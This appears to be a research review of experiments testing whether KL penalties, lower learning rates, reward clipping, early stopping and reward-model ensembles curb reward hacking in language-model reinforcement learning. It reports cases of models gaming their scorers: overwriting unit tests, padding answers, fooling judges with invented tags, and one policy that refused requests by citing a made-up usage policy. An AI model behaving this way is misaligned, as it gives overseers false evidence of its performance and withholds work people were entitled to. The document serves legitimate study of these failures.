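# Do the standard operator remedies for reward hacking work? Evidence on KL penalties, learning rates, reward clipping, early stopping and reward-model ensembles

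## What is reward hacking, and what can the operator of a training run change?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model raises its measured score without doing the task its designers intended. Designers can seldom write down everything they want from a response, so they train on a score that captures only part of it, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns that score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, points out that a trick that satisfies the reward gets the same reinforcement as a genuine solution.

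Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training large language models. When a model's score rises for the wrong reasons, the operator of the training run can turn to several usual remedies. They can penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, lower the learning rate, cap extreme rewards, stop the run earlier, or combine scores from several reward models.

Padding answers is a simple example of reward hacking. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to answer questions, using as the reward a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. On one set of questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and only 2% of the gain in reward was unrelated to length. Longer answers can be more informative, as the paper acknowledges, but a model that has mainly learned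 to write more has not learned much about answering questions.

The other example comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real tests. Some responses defined a run_tests() that did nothing. Others printed the test values without checking them, or tested for the wrong answer that the solution gave. According to an earlier write-up by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training* (2025), 0.09% of responses exploited or tried to exploit the loophole before training, and about 79% exploited it after training.

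### The training loop

Both exploits arose from the same training loop. The model being trained is called the policy, and for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. At each step, the operator's software draws some prompts and samples responses from the policy, so one prompt can produce several different responses. A scorer gives each response a number. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the next step uses the updated policy.

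In the LeetCode runs, each step used 16 prompts with 16 responses to each, or 256 responses. A run of 400 steps therefore scored 102,400 responses without anyone having to read them, and went through the 992 training problems about six and a half times.

Training can only reinforce behavior that the policy already samples. At a rate of 0.09%, a batch of 256 would contain an attempt at the test-overwriting exploit roughly once every four or five steps, and some attempts fail. That is still frequent enough for the algorithm to learn the exploit, because each success makes the next one slightly more likely.

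### What the score measures

The proxy reward is the number that training maximises. It only approximates the true reward, which is the quality the designers want. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the proxy is faulty whenever it ranks responses differently from the true reward. The survey also cites a strict definition of reward hacking, under which optimising the proxy must lower the expected true reward. Here the term also covers behaviour that raises the proxy reward and leaves the true reward unchanged. An exploit is any particular reward-hacking behaviour, such as padding.

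Proxy rewards for language models mostly come from a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic check.

A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as the better. Singhal and colleagues used the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, which turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

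A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to the recorded preferences as closely as possible. The fit may still be poor. On pairs held out from training, the reward model behind the 230-token answers picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade responses, and the grade is the reward. Wong and colleagues built a medical environment in which a much larger model compared each response with a physician's answer to the same patient. Agreement with the physician earned 1 point. A wrong response that agreed with a suggestion in the patient's question earned 0.5, a rule the researchers added to imitate a judge biased toward flattery. In a sample of 50 comparisons, human raters agreed with the judge 96% of the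 time, so the weakness lay almost entirely in the partial credit. During training, responses began to include phrases such as "You're absolutely right", although the phrases themselves earned nothing.

An automatic check is a program, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Such checks look more objective than a learned scorer, and they do not drift or have learned preferences, but they are narrow and can have loopholes. *SimHack* (2026), which also uses LeetCode problems, gives 0.5 points if the code compiles, plus 3 points if it passes either the full tests or a weaker check that the loophole exposes. A successful exploit therefore earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution.

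The policy can also learn padding gradually, because a slightly longer answer can score slightly higher, whereas a response either replaces the tests or does not. A remedy that works on padding may therefore do little for test-overwriting, and vice versa.

### The penalised objective

Operators rarely maximise the proxy reward alone. They usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of some earlier model, most often the one the run started from. The objective is then to maximise

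E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, r(x, y) is the proxy reward, and E[…] is the average over prompts and responses. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference model, π_ref. The operator sets the weight β, which is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty.

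To compute the divergence, one samples responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A response that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model would has a log ratio of about 2.3 nats. Singhal and colleagues used a weight of 0.04 in their standard runs, so such a response would lose 0.09 points of reward. The penalty is larger for a response that the reference model would almost never produce, but it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so a hundredfold increase in probability is penalized twice as much as a tenfold one.

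The KL penalty lowers the reward for responses that are unlikely under the reference model, whether or not they are exploits. It therefore also penalizes a policy for learning to solve harder problems, which requires moving away from the reference model.

### PPO and GRPO

The objective doesn't specify how to update the weights, and most experiments on these remedies use one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older one, PPO. It samples a batch from the policy, makes several updates on that batch, then samples again. For each choice it estimates an advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected, and it makes choices with a positive advantage more likely. The expectation comes from a value model, a separate network (or part of one) that learns to predict rewards during the run.

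PPO also discourages large changes in each round of updates. It divides the new probability of a choice by its probability before the round. Once that ratio leaves a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out doesn't improve the training objective. This restraint also helps ordinary learning. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with it and −0.39 without any restraint, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

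Schulman and colleagues use the terms "clipping" and "KL penalty" differently from how they are used for reward hacking remedies. Their clipping applies to a ratio of probabilities, whereas reward clipping limits the reward itself. The KL penalty they tried measures distance from the policy just before each update. It slows the policy's movement but doesn't keep it near any fixed point, since many small updates can add up to any distance. The KL penalty that operators strengthen against reward hacking measures distance from a fixed reference model, so it penalizes the total change.

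GRPO, the newer algorithm, does without the value model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives memory as the main reason, because a value model is often as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and judges each against the others:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

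The LeetCode reward illustrates how this formula treats an exploit. Suppose that, of 16 responses to a problem, three are correct, one overwrites the tests, and twelve compile but fail. The first four earn 3.5 each and the other twelve earn 0.5, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. The exploit and the correct solutions all get the same advantage, +1.73. If the problem is harder, so that one response overwrites the tests and the other 15 compile but fail, the mean drops to 0.69, the standard deviation drops to 0.73, and the exploit's advantage rises to +3.87. A response gets the largest advantage when it is the only one to earn the high reward, and on problems the model cannot solve, that response will be an exploit.

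If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages.

Values of β are not comparable between PPO and GRPO. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that GRPO in its standard form puts the KL term directly in the loss, the quantity that the update minimises. In the common PPO set-up, the operator subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO's β therefore weighs divergence against rescaled advantages, while PPO's weighs it against raw reward. Wong and colleagues used β = 0.001 with GRPO and Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 with PPO, but the first penalty should not be read as one-fortieth as strict as the second.

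### The five remedies

Each of the customary remedies takes hold of the loop at a different place.

| Remedy | What the operator changes | Part of the loop | Why people expect it to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Raises β | The objective | The policy stays near the kind of response on which the scorer is reliable |
| Lower learning rate | Shrinks each change to the weights | The update | The policy moves less per step and is less likely to lurch into an exploit |
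| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards beyond a fixed limit | The reward, after scoring and before the update | Extreme scores bring no extra gain |
| Early stopping | Ends the run sooner, or keeps an earlier saved copy of the model | The number of steps | True reward often peaks while proxy reward is still rising |
| Reward-model ensemble | Combines the scores of several reward models | The scorer | One model's error may not be shared by the others |

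The case for the KL penalty is that reward models become unreliable outside the limited range of responses they were trained on. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation pushes the policy out of that range, into regions where superficial features dominate the score. Early stopping has a similar rationale. *Lecture 9*, part of the teaching material for Lambert's textbook, explains that optimising the proxy usually improves the true objective early in training and then makes it worse. This suggests there is a good time to stop, but the operator needs a measurement other than the proxy reward to find it, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall.

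Ensembles depend on the assumption that different reward models err in different ways, so that their disagreement exposes a response that one of them has overrated. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) presents this as a hope and shows a wordy reply that failed to answer the request but still got a positive score from every model in the ensemble.

Of the five remedies, only the ensemble replaces the scorer, while the other four leave its faults in place. Under a stronger KL penalty or a lower learning rate, a response can still overwrite the tests and earn 3.5 points for it. Wang and colleagues object more generally that optimizing an unreliable proxy less strongly does not make it reliable. This is a reason to suspect that the four remedies do little more than delay reward hacking. However, an exploit that is rare enough at the start might stay rare until the run ends if the penalty outweighs what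 the exploit earns.

An operator who knows about a loophole can usually close it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied a model that could rewrite its own test function, and acknowledges that removing access to the tests is generally simpler than the intervention it proposes. The five remedies appeal to operators because they don't require knowing about the loophole. An operator can raise the KL penalty or halve the learning rate without finding an exploit, or even being sure that there is one.

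A remedy of this kind may remove the exploit, so that the behaviour stays rare however long training continues and the policy still learns the task. It may only delay the exploit, so that the same behaviour takes over later in training. Or it may suppress the exploit by suppressing learning in general, so that the policy improves less at the task than intended. A chart of the exploit's frequency over the first few hundred steps can look the same in all three cases.

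## How can a test tell whether a remedy removed the exploit or only delayed it?

A remedy may remove an exploit, delay it, slow all learning, or lead the policy to a different exploit. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher has to track both the proxy reward and the true reward in a run long enough for the two to diverge.

### Four possible outcomes

The numbers in this table are invented. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of problems on which the policy earns the proxy reward, and the second is the percentage it really solves.

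| Outcome | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20 / 20 | 85 / 15 | 98 / 5 | 98 / 5 |
| Exploit removed | 20 / 20 | 28 / 28 | 35 / 35 | 37 / 37 |
| Exploit delayed | 20 / 20 | 28 / 28 | 60 / 22 | 98 / 5 |
| All learning held down | 20 / 20 | 21 / 21 | 22 / 22 | 22 / 22 |
| Exploit replaced by another | 20 / 20 | 28 / 28 | 55 / 24 | 95 / 8 |

If a remedy removes the exploit, the proxy and true reward curves rise and level off together. If it only delays the exploit, they rise together for a while, then the proxy reward jumps and the true reward falls. If it holds down all learning, both curves stay nearly flat, and the exploit is rare because the policy has hardly changed. If the policy replaces the original exploit with another, the curves look much the same as they do for delay, but the original exploit stays rare, so a researcher who counted only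 that exploit would report a success. At step 200, removal, delay and replacement look the same.

Results from real experiments are less clear-cut. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test, and let them edit both. A model earns the proxy reward if the test file reports success, but it earns the true reward only if its expression reaches the original target using each of the original numbers once. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned some models on 2,000 example solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of cheating examples affected only how quickly the exploit spread, and all three versions ended up cheating about 80% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 5% version leveled off at about 19%, well below the other two. Using fewer cheating examples therefore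 only delayed the exploit in the Llama model but lastingly reduced it in the Qwen model.

In the same environment, a strict instruction not to tamper with the tests kept cheating below 20%, but the true reward fell to zero. Someone who looked only at the cheating rate would have called this a success.

The puzzle also had more than one exploit. A 7B model that had seen cheating examples almost always rewrote the test file. A 3B model that went straight into reinforcement learning changed the target number instead, so locking the test file would not have stopped it. Wong and colleagues saw one exploit replace another while building a task in which a model writes short biographies. The policy started to return extremely simple statements, so they added a penalty for text with a low reading level.

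Some researchers say explicitly that their method delays the exploit. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict updates to directions taken from clean training. They report that this "delays shortcut exploitation" on mathematics problems and better preserves performance.

### Measuring the true reward

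All of this assumes that someone can measure the true reward. For open-ended answers, that would mean asking people, which is too expensive to do at every checkpoint. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. They trained the policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model, without using those scores in training.

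This gives a complete curve of "true" reward, but the gold model is only a model of what people prefer. Gao and colleagues point out that their design misses any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. All of theirs had the same architecture, so the gold model and the proxy may make some of the same errors. An exploit that earned high reward from both would raise both curves and look like real learning.

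When the loophole is known, a program can detect the exploit exactly, but the measured hacking rate still depends on what the researchers count as hacking. In the LeetCode experiments, Wong and colleagues count a response only if it replaces the tests and its code fails the real ones. *SimHack* also counts a response whose code passes the real tests, if the test function in that response would accept wrong answers. If a policy always replaces the tests with useless ones but still solves 30% of the problems, its hacking rate is 70% by the narrower definition and 100% by the broader one.

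Wong and colleagues removed from training every response that met their definition of the exploit, but the exploit still became common in four of ten runs. The definition didn't cover failed attempts at the exploit or correct solutions that also replaced the tests, so these responses stayed in training and kept reinforcing the habit of replacing tests.

Planted loopholes also tend to be simple. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that cheating in their puzzle is overt and happens within a single response, unlike an exploit that a model hides or spreads over a long task. One improvement is to plant several loopholes, so that researchers can see whether a policy that stops using one starts using another. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes coding tasks with three loopholes: the policy can make every comparison return "equal", exit with a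 success code before the tests run, or alter the test report.

Even an exact measure can mislead if it adds different qualities together. In the biography task, performance was mainly the sum of scores for detail, correctness and quality. Training on a reward that counted detail twice raised this total from 0.96 to 1.46, although correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The policy had filled the biographies with invented dates and names.

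When a task has neither an exact check nor a gold reward model, a stronger AI judge can evaluate the policy. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy against one AI grader and evaluated it with a panel of three frontier models from different families. A panel makes the result less dependent on any one judge, but the judges may still make the same mistakes. In one of Wong and colleagues' experiments, a judge penalized suspected cheating during training, and its accuracy fell by 43% as the policy adapted. Accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges that the policy had never trained against. The researchers say that stronger judges or better prompts might have lost less accuracy.

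It therefore helps to compare the referee's scores with human ratings, preferably on responses from late in training, where the referee is most likely to be wrong.

### Comparing along a frontier

Most of the standard remedies slow the policy down, so comparing runs at a fixed step is misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a run without a KL penalty has diverged 10 nats from the starting model by step 100 and has a true reward of 0.6. By step 400 it has diverged 40 nats and its true reward has fallen to 0.3. A run with the penalty is at 10 nats and a true reward of 0.6 at step 400. The penalty appears to have doubled the true reward, but the operator could have had the same 0.6 by stopping the first run at step 100.

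The solution is to plot true reward against divergence instead of steps and compare the frontiers, meaning the best true reward at each amount of divergence. If the two curves coincide, the penalty has only slowed the policy's movement along the same path, which is what Gao and colleagues found in their setting. If the penalized run had reached 0.7 at 10 nats, the penalty would have improved the path. When the exploit is padding, response length can replace divergence.

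However, divergence is a poor measure for comparing different kinds of optimization. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Choosing the best of 1,000 adds only about 6 nats of divergence, and reinforcement learning needs far more for a similar gain. A policy can also change in ways that add divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. Two methods that both reach 10 nats may therefore not have optimized equally hard against the reward model. A frontier is most informative when the runs differ only in the remedy.

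### What a fair test needs

A fair test includes runs with the loophole but no remedy, and runs without the loophole. Each condition has several seeds and the same amount of tuning, and all runs continue past the usual end of training.

The exploit has to appear in the run without a remedy, and researchers can't take this for granted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce reward hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had a checker that it could fool and a secure checker for comparison. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions, and varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than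 the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits in that gap were genuine but faulty attempts at a solution that had passed inadequate tests.

If EleutherAI had added a KL penalty to these runs, it would have seen almost no reward hacking and might have credited the penalty. Similarly, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without any cheating examples learned to cheat, so a remedy tried on one of the other six would have had no cheating to prevent.

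Qwen models can find exploits, so inability wasn't the problem. EleutherAI later fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, and EleutherAI decided to continue with GPT-OSS. But Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite tests without that instruction, so the control has to use the same model and loophole as the run with the remedy, not just a model from the same family.

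A run without the loophole shows how much the policy could have learned. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the model Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems when it was trained with a loophole and no remedy. Almost any remedy would seem to protect learning compared with that result. Wong and colleagues therefore compare each remedy with three baselines: the untrained model, a model trained without the loophole, and a model trained with the loophole and no remedy.

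A test needs several seeds because runs with identical settings can turn out very differently. *SimHack* has ten real runs for each of eight training set-ups. When the median onset of five runs was used to predict that of the other five, the error averaged 23.5%, and for one set-up it was 45%. If an exploit appears a fifth later with a remedy than without it, the delay may therefore be due to chance.

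Chance matters even more when the exploit appears in only some runs. In the filtering experiment, it became common in four runs out of ten. At that rate, a researcher would have about a 60% chance of seeing no problem in one run and about a 22% chance (0.6³) of seeing none in three. Even ten clean runs would not prove that the exploit was gone, because an exploit that breaks out in a quarter of all runs would still be absent from ten in a row about 6% of the time.

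Tuning can also bias a comparison. If a researcher tries ten values of β and compares the best of them with a single run without a penalty, some of the difference will be luck. Wong and colleagues chose their settings once, on the coding task, and used them for every condition. This is a reasonable way to test a monitor, but it can't fully test remedies that are themselves settings, because a learning rate chosen for one β may be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings and caution that their result on the KL penalty may be sensitive to them.

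Finally, the runs have to be long enough. *SimHack* measures onset as the step at which half of the responses exploit the loophole, and it records the last step as the onset for runs that never reach that level. An exploit that would have reached it one step later therefore gets the same onset as one that never would have. Wong and colleagues extended one set of runs from 400 to 800 steps to check for such delays. But longer runs help only if the policy is still learning. Many runs, including theirs, gradually reduce the learning rate, which can flatten the curves near the end even if the exploit would otherwise have kept spreading.

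### Before or after the exploit appears

A remedy applied after the operator has noticed the exploit has a harder task than one in place from step 0, because it has to reverse a common behavior rather than keep a rare one rare.

Suppose that in a GRPO group of 16 responses to a LeetCode problem, 14 overwrite the tests and two are honest attempts that compile but fail. Each exploit gets an advantage of about +0.38 and each honest attempt about −2.65, so training discourages honest attempts. Once all 16 responses use the exploit and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the policy.

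A KL penalty toward the original model would pull the policy back toward its earlier behavior. But if the operator restarts from a recent checkpoint and uses it as the reference model, the penalty helps preserve any exploit the policy had already learned. Testers should therefore report when the remedy began and which reference model it used.

A model that rarely cheats at step 0 may also have already learned a tendency to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. The model almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but it cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. When they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any remedy they applied during reinforcement learning.

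### Single runs, logs and developers' remarks

If the exploit takes over in even one run despite a high KL penalty, that penalty is not a reliable safeguard in that setting. A single clean run is much weaker evidence that the remedy works, because the exploit might not have appeared without the remedy, or might have appeared with another seed.

A training log can show when the exploit spread and whether a change in settings came before or after. If the log records only the proxy reward, the operator can't use it to tell an exploit from real learning, since both raise that reward. An independent measure of the true reward makes it possible to tell them apart, but the log still doesn't show what would have happened without the change. To find that out, the operator would have to go back to the checkpoint before the change and continue training both with and without the remedy, preferably several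 times.

Developers of large models rarely publish such comparisons. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, note that most known cases were found after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. A developer's report that a lower learning rate fixed a problem is good evidence that the problem became less visible, but weak evidence that the learning rate was the cause, especially if the team also changed the data or repaired the scorer. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect draws on its experience of training models in many domains to argue that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on a faulty reward. If so, a fix that worked in one run may fail in another that has the same loophole but different data or settings.

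## Does a KL penalty stop a model from exploiting a reward model or an AI judge?

Experiments disagree on whether a KL penalty helps, though less than they seem to, because they measured different things. In the study that later work uses as its baseline, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. In a more recent study, a model solved 1.9% of a set of school mathematics problems after training without a penalty and 55.5% after training with one.

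### The baseline experiment

In their main runs, Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxies of different sizes, with no KL penalty. The score from the hidden gold reward model followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

R is the gold reward, measured relative to the starting policy, and KL is the policy's divergence from that starting policy. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is different from the KL penalty weight, which is usually also written β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward is 1.45 at 4 nats, 1.78 at 25 nats and 0.79 at 100 nats. It rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. In the real data, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, but β shrank as that model grew. With a larger proxy, a policy could therefore move further from its starting point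 before the gold reward began to fall.

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size. They used PPO, included the KL penalty in the reward, and repeated the run with several penalty weights. Gold reward plotted against KL divergence followed the same curve in all the runs. A heavier penalty only made the policy settle earlier on that curve, an effect they call "akin to early stopping".

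Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, but under the heavier penalties it leveled off. A heavy enough penalty could therefore keep the policy short of the peak in true reward however long the run continued, rather than only delay when it gets there. But the operator gives up as much learning as by stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence, and has to choose the penalty weight without knowing where the peak is.

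The penalty also made the proxy reward more misleading. At the same KL divergence, penalized policies earned more proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no more gold reward. An operator who saw only the proxy reward would think the penalty had made training more efficient.

Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on hyperparameters. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each round of updates, which indirectly slows its divergence from the starting model. They did not know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less reward hacking than the explicit penalty.

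### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar hump in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Like the KL penalty, a weight β sets how strongly the method holds the policy to the reference model.

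The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts. They tried three methods with seven values of β each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Loosening the constraint raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it. With loose constraints, the models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well.

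Deterioration depended on both the method and the model's size. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost at once. The 6.9B model showed little or no deterioration under IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected response. The same constraint setting can therefore be adequate for one model and far too loose for another.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length predicted how much training had changed its probability. At every model size, length was a better predictor when a tighter constraint had kept the policy from moving as far. They suggest that a policy with little room to move relies more on simple features of the data. If so, a stronger penalty could reduce the total change in the policy while making padding a larger share of that change.

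### Penalties against an AI judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the gold-scorer design to AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, graded responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of its grades, then used the fine-tuned models as judges in GRPO training. The gold judge evaluated the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts but took no part in the GRPO training.

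The judges that graded without reasoning first were easy to exploit. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. On ordinary responses, the 14B judge's grades had agreed closely with the gold judge's, at about 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

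Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty while training Llama-3.1-8B against the same 14B judge. They compared penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 against a run with no penalty. When evaluated by the gold judge, all five policies showed similar reward hacking. Liu and colleagues say this is consistent with the earlier result from Gao and colleagues.

According to the appendix, the policies reached high scores from the training judge when the penalty weight was larger than 0.01. A heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so the wording may have the direction reversed. Either way, none of the weights tested, which spanned a hundredfold range, kept the gold judge's score from falling. An even heavier penalty might have done so by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

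The same study shows that policies can exploit a gold judge. When the training judge reasoned before grading, the policies also scored well with the gold judge. In the best-known case, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a 4B judge earned its high scores by refusing the request, citing a usage policy it had invented to forbid that request, and adding a note that praised the refusal. It did this in all of the roughly 100 examples that the researchers checked. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

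Those runs had no KL penalty, and the penalty sweep did not include reasoning judges, so we don't know whether a penalty would have kept this exploit rare.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recommends correcting the reward itself, because a KL penalty does not fix a faulty proxy. It also notes that some recent large training runs have succeeded without a KL penalty. But if the proxy is more accurate near the reference model, a penalty can still help by keeping the policy closer to that model.

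### Evidence that the penalty helps

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and needs no reference model. The study trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes soon hacked the reward when trained with the entropy bonus, but training with the KL penalty stayed stable. For the 2.8B model, the entropy bonus still failed at a learning rate twenty times lower, and every such run finished below the model's starting win rate.

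These were single-seed runs, and the main comparison was with another form of regularization rather than with none. Gao and colleagues' account also predicts stability here, since a policy that stays near its starting point never reaches the falling part of the curve, and the penalized 6.9B policy diverged only slightly.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compared Qwen2.5 models trained with a KL penalty, with no penalty, and with their own method, gradient regularization. The table gives win rates on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

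| Task and scorer | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
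| GSM8K, automatic check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, automatic check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

On AlpacaFarm, the policies trained against reward models that had learned from GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final win rates. The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. A penalty still added 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 percentage points to the win rate at the three sizes, which suggests that it does more than substitute for early stopping.

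The size of that gain is uncertain. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the process three times for the 1.5B model, with a new starting model and reward model each time. The win rates with a KL penalty were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and the differences between repetitions were larger than the gain from the penalty. But within each repetition the methods shared a starting model and a reward model, so the comparison between methods is less noisy than the win rates across repetitions.

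In the GSM8K runs with an AI judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and graded correctness from 1 to 5. This grade was worth up to 2 points of reward, and good formatting up to 3 more. Without a KL penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B policy finished far below its accuracy before training. With the penalty, it finished 18 percentage points above its starting accuracy. Training the same model with the automatic check instead of the judge raised its accuracy to about 72%, so the penalty recovered much, but not all, of the lost learning.

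The penalty helped the 0.5B model much less. The gain of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance, because there were only three seeds per condition and the standard deviation between seeds was 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it.

When an automatic check scored the answers, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by 7.9 points, much more than the spread between seeds. The correctness reward was reliable, and the penalty mostly kept the model from learning. The researchers reused a weight of 0.05 from other experiments without tuning it, so a lighter penalty might have lowered accuracy less.

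### Reference resets

A KL penalty toward the starting model becomes a growing obstacle as the policy improves. Reference resets let the policy move on by changing the point from which the penalty measures distance:

1. The operator trains the policy with a fairly strong KL penalty toward the reference model.
2. After a set number of updates, usually 200 in these experiments, a copy of the current policy becomes the new reference model.
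3. Training continues from the same weights, with the penalty now measured from the new reference, and the cycle repeats.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the final summaries against reference summaries.

| Model | Before training | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
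|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

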